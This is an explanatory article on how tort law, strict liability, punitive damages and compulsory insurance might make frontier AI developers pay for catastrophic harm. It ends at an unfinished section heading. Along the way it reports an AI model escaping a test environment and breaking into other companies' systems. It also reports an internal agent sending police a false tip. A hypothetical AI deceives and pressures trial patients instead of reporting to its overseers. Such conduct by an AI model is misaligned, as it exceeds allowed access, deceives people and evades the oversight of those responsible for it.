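# Liability for catastrophic AI risk and why legislatures adopted little of it

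## How tort liability works and where catastrophe defeats it

Liability for catastrophic AI risk concerns who should pay when an advanced AI system kills people or destroys property on a very large scale, and whether the prospect of paying would make such a disaster less likely. The debate centers on frontier developers, the handful of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People worry, for example, that a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, carry out a cyberattack on a power grid, or escape its operators' control. Several legal scholars propose to govern these risks mainly by making developers pay, through stricter liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance. Other scholars think this would fail or cause harm of its own. Legislatures have adopted little of what the proponents recommend, though US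 politicians of both parties were taking up liability in new forms in late 2026.

### The rules of tort

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro and the best-known advocate of using tort law against AI catastrophe, gave the examples of a car crash, a punch in the face and a key dragged along someone's car.

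The ordinary standard is negligence, under which a defendant pays only if he failed to take reasonable care. *Your AI Breaks It?* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a driver who runs someone over. The court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm he caused, however careful he was. AI policy writer Dean Ball illustrates this with a neighbour's dog in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*. If the dog gets through the fence and damages a car, the neighbour owes for the damage no matter how good the fence was. US courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon activities that stay highly risky even when people do them carefully. The standard example is blasting with dynamite.

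Product liability covers defective goods that a business sells or distributes. In a classic Californian case from 1944, a soft-drink bottle burst in a waitress's hand. One of the judges, Roger Traynor, argued for strict liability because an injured customer can hardly work out what went wrong in the factory. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) explains that the modern doctrine is a hybrid. A bottler is strictly liable for one bottle that left the plant cracked. If the complaint is about the design of every bottle, many courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which comes close to asking whether the bottler was careful.

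The claimant must also prove causation, which in a negligence case means showing that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. A motorist who drives at noon with a broken headlight is careless, but if he hits a cyclist, the headlight probably had nothing to do with it. Judges do relax this rule when proof is hard to obtain. Ramakrishnan cites a 1962 case in which a sailor went overboard and the crew noticed he was missing more than five hours after anyone had last seen him. The captain made no attempt to rescue him. No one could show that a search would have found him, but the appeals court awarded full damages.

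A claimant who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover losses such as hospital bills, lost wages and pain. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter. Under current law, Weil told Filan, they can do so only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed the compensatory award. So a driver who glanced away for a second would not owe punitive damages, but one who raced a friend past a school might.

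### Why paying for harm should produce care

The economic case for tort liability starts from the fact that those who take risks often do not bear the harm. If OpenAI sells a model and the buyer uses it in a way that injures a stranger, the price of the model does not include the cost of the injury. Economists call such a cost an externality, and liability makes the firm pay it.

Suppose a firm spends *x* on precautions, and an accident that does harm *H* then happens with probability *p(x)*. The total expected cost to society is *x + p(x)H*, and the best *x* is the one at which another dollar of precaution reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. A strictly liable firm bears that same total, so the level of spending that is best for the firm is also best for society. For example, suppose extra testing would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. Expected harm would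 fall by $4 million, so the firm would buy the testing if it cost $2 million and skip it if it cost $6 million, and either choice would minimize society's total expected cost.

Negligence leads to the same result in a different way. A firm that meets the court's standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so if the court sets the standard correctly, meeting it is the firm's cheapest option. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the assumptions these economic proofs require: rational actors with perfect information, no insurance, no market failures, and courts that work as intended.

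Even on those assumptions, negligence and strict liability differ in how much of an activity they lead people to undertake. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer road because it is prettier. The detour endangers more pedestrians, but hardly any judge would let a jury find it negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for the extra accidents, so he would consider them when choosing his route. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether releasing a powerful AI model resembles the detour.

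A liability-first policy makes this mechanism the main control on AI. The state lets developers decide which tests to run and when a model is safe enough, and makes them pay if people get hurt. The alternative is for officials to write rules and check compliance before any harm occurs, for instance by requiring a licence to train a large model or a safety test before release. Weil told Filan that liability should come first because nobody in government or in the companies yet knows how to make these systems safe, so the job of finding out should fall on the companies, where most of the expertise is. A developer that expected to pay for a small chance of disaster might hold a model back for six months until better tools arrived. Weil still accepts some rules set in advance, provided they do not displace tort claims, and *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and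 Anderljung, 2024) considers what tort can do both before and after regulators are in place.

### The judgment-proof problem

This analysis assumes that the firm can pay. A defendant who cannot pay the damages it owes is judgment-proof, and liability beyond its assets does not deter it. The economist Steven Shavell worked out the consequences in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. If a strictly liable firm has total assets *A*, smaller than *H*, its expected liability is *p(x)A* rather than *p(x)H*, and it chooses its precautions as if the worst possible accident would cause only *A* in harm.

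For catastrophic AI risk, the gap could be enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm and its developer can pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is $100 million, or 1% of that. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion in expected harm but save the developer only $50 million, so a developer considering only its own finances would reject it. The developer also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. Reducing the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would be worth $9 billion in expectation to everyone else and nothing to the developer, which would be bankrupt either way.

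Insurance raises the ceiling, but current policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, Weil told Filan. At the $10 million per life that US regulators use, that is roughly 1,000 deaths. Anything too large for a damages award or an insurance policy to cover is an uninsurable risk, and at the far end of the scale there may be no working court left in which to sue. (Weil's remedy, punitive damages for near misses, is an attempt to collect for such risks before they come true.)

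Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a developer can't pay for the harm it causes. A strictly liable developer loses everything after a catastrophe, whatever precautions it took. Under negligence, a careful developer has some chance of persuading a jury and keeping its assets, so it has a reason to take extra care even when the harm far exceeds its means. He imagines a developer with $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and must choose among safety regimes. The costs and probabilities below are his; the last two columns follow by multiplication, taking each cost as the full price of that regime.

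| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus developer's expected payout under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

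Society does best with the comprehensive regime, but a strictly liable developer does best with the basic one. A negligence rule only partly fixes this mismatch. If a jury would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million for it and owes nothing more, which is less than the $60 million it would expect to pay with the basic regime. But if the jury would insist on the comprehensive regime, the developer is better off buying the basic one and risking its $5 billion. The comprehensive regime would become its cheapest choice only if it had about $30 billion to lose, or $37.5 billion under strict liability. Ramakrishnan's point therefore holds, but on his own figures the developer's size matters much more than the choice of rule, and he regards the problem as severe under either.

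He adds a worse possibility. If a developer has already caused a harm it cannot pay for, its best hope before the trial may be to rush out a more powerful model that earns enough to save the company. The developer has little to lose if that model also goes wrong, because it already faced ruin.

### What US courts would probably decide today

Tort law applies to AI by default unless a statute removes liability, as Ball writes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, and no US statute protects software in general. Courts would have to apply it to mass harm by analogy, because the early suits against chatbot companies mostly concern individual deaths. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, is a primer on the question that covers both harm that models inflict and harm that people use them to inflict.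 In a newer and fuller article from 2026, Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Weil, who wants a stricter rule, describes current law the same way.

If people died, duty would be easy to establish, since anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care. But negligence covers purely financial loss and emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. A model that defrauded millions of people without physically hurting any of them could leave most of them with no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan wants judges to close that gap.

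Whether a developer breached its duty of care is harder to predict. Weil expects a developer to escape liability if it did the standard training, testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. Ramakrishnan thinks a jury could find the release itself careless. He points to a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or ought to know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no AI developer that had defended itself by arguing that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict. Developers plead careful testing instead, as OpenAI did when it was sued by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT. A few pleadings are weak evidence of what a jury would do after a catastrophe. Under a 2025 California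 statute, a defendant cannot escape civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

Many of the feared disasters involve a criminal who misuses the model, and older cases differ on whether a company must guard against misuse by others. Courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers hold a driving licence, but Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that whoever keeps anthrax must guard against its theft and use as a weapon. A developer whose poor security let someone steal a model and kill people with it would closely resemble the keeper of the anthrax. It is much less clear how a court would treat a developer that sold a useful, reasonably guarded model to a customer who then tricked the model into helping with an attack. Some people in the industry, including the computer scientist Andrew Ng, think that liability should attach only to specific applications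 and never to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls the no-liability position indefensible, but he does not claim to know how much exposure negligence law should create. Victims could also fail to prove causation. If the attackers used a model that anyone can download, the victims may never establish which model it was, whereas a model that runs on the developer's own servers can leave logs.

Courts could instead declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity, as Weil urges, but precedent is against it. Judges have generally declined to apply that category to sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to their users. The current Restatement, a summary of tort law that judges often follow, also excludes any activity in common use, and frontier AI development becomes more common with each new developer.

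Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case that a mother brought over her son's death, a federal trial judge in Florida treated a chatbot as a product because the complaint traced the harm to alleged defects in its design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The judge did not address Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. She also refused to certify an early appeal, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling binds no other court. Courts also disagree about ordinary software. A Missouri appeals court has held that a ride-hailing app is a product, while a California trial court has held that social media platforms are not.

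Treating AI as a product would help many claimants, but product liability covers only goods that a business sells or distributes. It would therefore exclude some of the most worrying cases, such as harm from a stolen model or from one that a developer runs only inside its own company. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked into another company's database. OpenAI had not distributed that model, so under Ramakrishnan's reading of the doctrine the victim would have to sue in negligence.

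More rulings are coming. In February 2026 a California court joined twelve suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In April a federal judge let another suit continue, over a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The judge decided only that a parallel case in state court was not a reason to dismiss the suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, has started a project on *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, and Ramakrishnan is one of the two scholars leading the drafting.

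## The case for strict liability and punitive damages

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) addresses two gaps in current law: a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, and no developer could pay for the worst disasters. It recommends three main changes. Developers would be strictly liable for harm that comes from training and deploying advanced AI. After a small accident, juries could award punitive damages for the much larger disaster the developer had risked. Developers would also have to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models.

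### What a careful developer does not pay for

Suppose a model has passed every standard industry test and still has a 1% chance of causing a blackout that costs $5 billion. If the developer waited six months for better safeguards, the chance would fall to 0.2% and the developer would lose $20 million in profit. Waiting would be better for society, because the $40 million in expected harm it would prevent exceeds the lost profit. A strictly liable developer would wait, because it would expect to lose $50 million in damages if it released the model now and only $30 million in damages and profit if it waited. Under negligence, the developer would release the model now if a jury would accept the standard tests as reasonable care.

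Weil doubts that a jury would get to consider the six months. A claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024), declining to build or deploy the system does not count as one under current law. Ramakrishnan thinks a jury could fault the release itself, so he would see a smaller gap here.

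Anthropic took a position between the two in a 2024 letter to California lawmakers. It favoured holding companies liable for actual catastrophes, but only where a company's safety plan fell short of best practices or relevant standards and the shortfall contributed to the catastrophe. Weil pointed out that the letter also called AI safety a young field in which best practices are still a matter of original research. A developer could follow all of them and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid, and Weil would hold that developer liable too.

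Henson (2024) also thinks strict liability suits AI, but for a different reason. In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, Henson argues that the people who make AI have acknowledged that even they do not know what it can do, for good or ill.

One objection is that these rules would slow down useful AI. Weil answers that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, customers will pay a little more for it and the developer will release it at about the same pace. He thinks liability would substantially delay a release only when the expected damages came close to the benefits, and that society should want developers to hesitate in those cases.

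A tax on dangerous models would also make developers pay for risk, and Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax, but he told Filan that he prefers lawsuits for AI. Carbon dioxide is easy to tax because every ton does the same damage, and it is hard to sue over because a flood victim can hardly sue everyone who ever drove a car. Victims of AI can often name the system that hurt them, but two models of the same size may differ enormously in how dangerous they are, so a tax on size would charge careful and careless developers the same amount. Weil calls liability a "misalignment tax" because it falls on systems that do what nobody wanted them to do.

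### Whether training a frontier model resembles blasting

Courts could impose strict liability without a new statute if they treated frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil argues that training and deploying systems that their makers cannot reliably predict or control belongs in that category, as keeping a pet tiger does. The rule applies only to harm that comes from what makes the activity dangerous, such as the tiger's bite. If a driver for an AI company hit a cyclist on the way to a data center, the cyclist would still have to prove negligence.

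A harmful system often involves several companies, such as one that trains the model, another that adapts it to a particular task and a third that sells it. Weil told Filan that the victim could sue all three, and that the court would have to decide which steps were abnormally dangerous. A firm whose step was not abnormally dangerous would be liable only if it had been negligent. In most states, he said, the victim can collect full damages from any one of the liable firms, which can then recover a share from the others.

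The doctrine goes back to an English case of 1868, *Rylands v Fletcher*. A mill owner's new reservoir burst into disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine, and he had to pay although he had not been careless himself. The judges reasoned that anyone who keeps something likely to do harm if it escapes is responsible for the damage when it does. Deven Desai, a business-law professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applies that reasoning to AI in *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, November 2026). He writes that a lawyer could invoke the doctrine if a company loses control of software that is supposed to stay in a sandbox (a space isolated from the rest of a computer or network). He adds that companies have made such cases easier to argue by describing the dangers themselves. Anthropic, for instance, spent many pages on extraordinary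 risks when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

The July 2026 escape gave the argument a real example when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, recounts that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed that the model had breached several other services as well. Porcaro argues that advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that no amount of care can remove, which is the core of the test for an ultrahazardous activity (an older name for an abnormally dangerous one). But the doctrine concerns physical harm, and the model took answers to a test of hacking skill. To apply the doctrine, a court would have to count that kind of intrusion as physical harm or extend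 the rule to cover it.

The exclusion for activities in common use is probably the bigger obstacle. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train frontier models, so the outcome may depend on which activity the judge considers. Desai thinks lawyers could make a strong case about a rogue system that most people cannot use. That argument would help if a system escaped from a laboratory, but much less if a terrorist misused a popular chatbot. But Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Weil himself accepts that he is asking judges to extend the doctrine. The judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, so a developer could win this point before a jury heard anything about the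 model.

### Charging for catastrophes that have not happened

Strict liability alone does not address harm that exceeds what a developer can pay. Weil uses punitive damages for that, an idea with a precedent in economics. In a 1998 *Harvard Law Review* article, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that punitive damages should make up for the times when a wrongdoer escapes liability. If a factory does $1 million of damage each time it dumps waste in a river, and victims trace the waste to the factory one time in four, the court should award $4 million when they succeed. The factory then expects to pay $1 million per dumping, which equals the harm it does to others.

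The factory in that example escapes liability because nobody catches it, while a developer that causes a large enough catastrophe escapes because it goes bankrupt or because no court is left to hear the case. Weil proposes adding the missing liability to the damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't recruit enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and pressures patients into taking part instead of reporting the problem to the people in charge, and some of them fall ill and sue. Their injuries are small enough to compensate, but the case shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people to complete its task. A more capable system with the same flaw might have waited for a chance to do something far worse.

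*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024) gives the formula for what each claimant should receive in punitive damages:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

- *S* is the punitive award to this claimant.
- *N* is the total expected harm, from the developer's conduct, that no award or policy could pay for.
- *CP* is this claimant's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for, across all claimants.
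- *EP* is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this claimant's injury. It measures how far precautions against this injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- *EA* is the average of those elasticities over all the compensable harms.

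*N* is the hardest of these to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each one, the chance that the model is capable of it, the chance that a capable model would do it, and the harm that would follow. For example, a 10% chance of capability, a 1% chance that a capable model would do it and $10 trillion in harm multiply to an expected harm of $10 billion. The total for the list is a lower bound on *N*, since the evaluators will have missed some ways.

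Very unlikely disasters can dominate the total. Weil gave Filan the example of a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million per life, the first risk adds $1 billion to *N*. The second adds $80 billion, even counting only the 8 billion people now alive. A developer with an even chance of earning $100 billion from that system would release it today, but would hold it back if it expected to pay $81 billion.

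The jury would estimate *N* as a reasonable person would have when the developer trained or released the model, given the information the developer had or should have had. Weil writes that the accident can help evaluators decide which dangers to examine but should not change their probabilities. He was slightly more flexible with Filan, saying that the way a system failed can reveal something about what its developer should have known. Juries would hear experts from both sides. Weil accepts that individual juries may be inaccurate as long as juries as a group are unbiased, because developers respond to what they expect to pay.

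The developer in the earlier example has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion in harm, so *N* is $10 billion. Suppose it expects ten near misses, each causing $50 million in compensable injuries. Each near miss then accounts for a tenth of the compensable harm and carries a tenth of *N*, or $1 billion before weighting.

Suppose that five of the near misses resemble the Hugging Face break-in and five resemble a death that led to a lawsuit in October 2026. The Conversation reports that the parents of Bowen Wan allege in that case that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication. Tighter containment and quicker monitoring would have prevented the break-in and would also help contain a much more dangerous model, so the elasticity for those cases might be 1. Better handling of medical questions would save patients but do little to stop an escape or a bioweapon,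 so an elasticity of 0.2 seems more plausible for the others. The average is 0.6.

| Kind of near miss | Elasticity (*EP*) | Relative weight (*EP/EA*) | Punitive award per near miss | Total for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from a test environment | 1 | 1.67 | $1,667 million | $8,333 million |
| Dangerous medical advice | 0.2 | 0.33 | $333 million | $1,667 million |

The weights change how the punitive damages are divided between the two kinds of case, but the total stays at $10 billion. The developer's behaviour depends on that total. Without punitive damages, a $1 billion safeguard that halved the catastrophic risk would save the developer only $50 million. Under the formula, it would cut expected punitive damages from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the developer would buy it.

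The developer would gain much less from measures that only reduced the number of near misses. If it prevented five of the ten without making the model any less likely to cause a catastrophe, the remaining five would each carry $2 billion in punitive damages on average. But if it prevented all ten, it would pay no punitive damages, even though the catastrophic risk would be as high as before. Weil concedes that liability could tempt companies to prevent the near misses and leave the danger in place, which is why he stresses elasticity so much. The weights focus the developer on the near misses that have most in common with the catastrophe.

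The scheme also requires that near misses be common. The developer has to be able to pay the punitive award, which limits the damages for each near miss. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss. If insurance stops at $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion, or about a million deaths at $10 million each. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit falls to $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths. A system clever enough to behave well until it could succeed in causing a catastrophe might give no warning at all. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring official approval before release, as for new drugs.

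Weil had one clear predecessor in AI policy, the economist Robin Hanson, who published a blog post called *Foom Liability* in February 2023. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself too quickly for anyone to keep up.) Hanson also wanted strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages, but he proposed a fixed formula, under which the owner of an AI that did harm *H* would owe (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᵏ. Lawmakers would choose the constants *M* and *F*, and *k* would be the number of warning signs, out of eight including self-improvement, deliberate deception and theft, that contributed to the harm. If *M* were zero and *F* were 2, three signs would multiply the damages by 8 and all eight by 256.

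Hanson wanted to leave judges and juries less discretion. Weil told Filan that he finds Hanson's formula arbitrary because it gives every sign the same weight and treats some matters of degree, such as how far a system is self-improving, as yes-or-no questions. He argues that his own formula is at least meant to calculate the right quantity, even though nobody can yet estimate its inputs well. Filan suggested compromising on a simple rule that would roughly track Weil's results. Weil welcomed the idea but said that nobody yet knew how to write such a rule.

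### What courts could change and what needs a statute

Courts made most of tort law and could make several of Weil's changes themselves. They could declare the training and deployment of advanced AI abnormally dangerous. They could also take a broader view of foreseeability in AI cases, as Weil wants. A defendant is ordinarily not liable for a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen, and a developer might argue that nobody could have predicted the exact route by which its model hurt someone.

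He would also raise the damages courts award for a death. American awards tend to be below the $10 million that regulators use to value a life, largely because they leave out what the life was worth to the victim. Awards that low deter too little, and in a catastrophe the shortfall would be multiplied by the number of dead.

The rules on punitive damages are much harder for courts to change. Judges would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and they have no precedent for basing an award on a disaster that didn't happen. Weil thinks courts have the power to change both rules, but they couldn't easily do it for AI alone, and the change would also apply to careless drivers and surgeons. A legislature could write a rule that applies only to AI. It could also require juries to use a particular formula, which Weil doubts judges would do.

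An ordinary statute could not override the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In the worked example, the punitive award is about 7 to 33 times the compensatory damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards far above nine times would be constitutional. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) lists these limits among its objections to Weil's scheme.

A legislature can also announce a liability rule in advance, while a court can only decide the case in front of it. A developer deciding today whether to release a model can't know what rule a judge will adopt after the first serious accident, and if AI capabilities rise very fast, there may be no time for such a case to work its way through the courts.

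Only a legislature could require insurance or send part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety research. The fund would reduce the windfall to victims, who could otherwise collect more than $1 billion for $50 million of harm. This would not weaken deterrence, which depends on how much the developer pays, regardless of who receives the money. The fund would also support safety research, which Weil admits liability does little to encourage, since a company that discovers a better way to control AI captures only a small part of the benefit.

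### How insurance ties the parts together

The effect of liability on developers depends on how they see the risk. A developer who thinks that catastrophe is impossible, or that near misses will be rare, will not worry about damages for either. Weil gave Filan the example of Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who doubted that AI posed an existential risk. An insurer is likely to be more cautious, because it loses money if it underestimates the danger.

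Weil would therefore require a company to have insurance before training or deploying an advanced model, and the required coverage would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would set the amount before training from the capabilities it expected, and again before deployment from those measured in tests. It would estimate the worst harm the model could do but would not decide whether the model was safe. The developer could go ahead if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. Weil considers this a better test of whether a model's benefits exceed its risks than a yes-or-no government licence.

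The amount of insurance available also affects punitive damages, because compensatory damages account for insurable harm and only uninsurable harm counts towards *N*. Weil's paper put the boundary at $1 trillion, far above the $10 billion he gives as the limit of current policies. Trout suggests that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of a $20 billion judgment. Weil would start with a low boundary and raise it if developers showed that they could get more cover. If a company bought a $100 billion policy, only harm above $100 billion would count towards *N*.

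Compulsory insurance achieves little without strong liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* to a group advising California on frontier AI. The group had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if a developer seldom owes anything under negligence law, the insurer can sell it a cheap policy without caring much how dangerous the model is.

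The other parts have the same weakness on their own. Courts award punitive damages only on top of a successful claim, so under a negligence rule the victims of a near miss would first have to prove carelessness, and if they failed, the developer would pay nothing for the catastrophe it had risked. Under strict liability without punitive damages, the insurer in the worked example would have reason to charge for the ten near misses, which together do $500 million of harm, but would ignore most of the $10 billion. The premium would therefore reflect roughly a twentieth of the total risk. With all three parts in place, the insurer would charge for the catastrophic risk too, and the developer would pay before anything went wrong. In New York and California, though, public policy forbids insurers to pay punitive damages, so a statute there would also have to lift that rule.

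Weil says the whole scheme would still miss some risks. If a company publishes a powerful model and its rivals respond by rushing out unsafe ones, nobody could sue the first company for the harm its rivals cause. He suggests that Meta's release of Llama 3.1 in 2024 might have had this effect. Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules, and governments that build their own AI would worry less about lawsuits than companies do.

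### From law review to model bill

Weil has kept the framework largely intact since 2024, when *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejected the view that tort should merely fill gaps until regulation arrives. In June 2025, *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) defended state liability rules against a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Weil also advises legislators and supported the strict liability bills in Rhode Island. The announcement for his February 2026 talk at Harvard listed the same three elements (Harvard College, 2026). In October he applied the argument to AI agents that act against their operators' wishes. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three legal changes to make companies answer for what their systems do as well as for catastrophic risks.

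By then more people shared his interest in strict liability. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, linked this to a series of incidents. Anthropic had just revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The White House had ordered frontier developers to disclose any similar cases. Kahn also warned that strict liability might not work and could discourage open-source AI.

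The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had already turned the idea into draft legislation. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), published in July, summarizes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that are powerful enough to cause that much harm. Victims could sue directly, and developers could not argue in their defense that the model had acted on its own. A developer that published its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which let anyone run and alter it) would remain liable for five years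 for catastrophes it could reasonably have foreseen.

Unlike Weil's plan, the institute's bill applies strict liability only once a catastrophe has happened, and its summary mentions neither punitive damages for near misses nor compulsory insurance. If an escaped model killed three people through a flaw that could have killed thousands, the families would have to rely on existing law, and the developer would owe nothing extra for having put thousands at risk. The bill would work best for disasters that cross its threshold but that the developer can still afford to pay for, such as a $5 billion blackout caused by a company worth hundreds of billions. A $10 trillion disaster would bankrupt the company with or without the bill.

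## The case for capped liability, compulsory insurance and state cover

Weil puts no upper limit on what a developer could owe. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a limit and argues that developers would take more care under it than under unlimited liability. The design comes from US nuclear power, where a reactor's owner must carry insurance, pays for a serious accident even if it was careful, and owes nothing above a set sum. In a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the state cover larger disasters and charge developers for the risk in advance. Trout wrote both papers as an independent researcher but has since joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would probably gain from a law requiring developers to buy it.

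### Limited, strict and exclusive liability

Trout's rules would apply to Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Lawmakers would have to write the exact test, which could be based on the money lost, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or whether the event hit critical infrastructure. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's bill, the definition includes near misses, so an escape like the one from OpenAI's test environment might qualify even though it destroyed little.

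The developer would be strictly liable for these events, though it could argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit their own losses. Trout thinks strict liability suits these events because the developer can usually prevent them more cheaply than anyone else, and because it exposes the public to far more danger than it faces from the public.

Liability under Trout's design would also be exclusive, which means that the developer would be the only defendant. Suppose a company builds the developer's model into control software and sells it to a utility, and a flaw in the model blacks out the region. Residents could not sue the utility or the software company, whereas Weil would let them sue any company in the chain that was liable.

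Exclusive liability makes the risk easier to insure. Without it, the utility, the software company and the developer might all hold policies that pay for the same blackout, and an insurer that had sold to all of them could lose three times on one event. With a single defendant, insurers can commit everything they are willing to risk to one policy, and the parties avoid years of litigation over how to divide the blame. But the utility then has less reason to be careful. In response, Trout relies on research that finds operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous.

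The cap is harder to justify, since it seems to reduce what developers owe. Trout argues that every developer already has a cap, because it can't pay more than it owns. If the law sets a cap well above that amount and requires insurance up to it, the developer's exposure goes up.

Under strict liability alone, Ramakrishnan's developer with $5 billion does best with the basic safety regime. Suppose instead that it must buy insurance for the whole $200 billion catastrophe, at a premium equal to the expected loss. With the basic regime, it would pay $10 million for safety and $2 billion for insurance. With the comprehensive regime, it would pay $200 million for safety and $200 million for insurance, so it would choose the comprehensive regime. This result depends on the insurer being able to tell which regime the developer has adopted.

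A law could require insurance with no cap, but Trout expects that the premiums would be prohibitive for risks this large and uncertain. He does not want to price developers out, because frontier AI could bring large benefits to people who never pay for it. He also argues that raising the cap beyond about $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less without making them more careful in what they still did, though he offers no data for this. Weil, who wants developers to hesitate over the riskiest releases, would be less troubled if they did less.

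Trout gives further reasons for making the insurance compulsory. The developers that get ahead in a race are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, a pattern economists call the winner's curse. Premiums would make even these developers pay for a risk they might otherwise ignore because a lawsuit seems remote. If insurance were voluntary, the riskiest developers would be the most eager to buy it, which would raise the price for everyone else. Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers and press them to be safer.

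### The Price-Anderson Act

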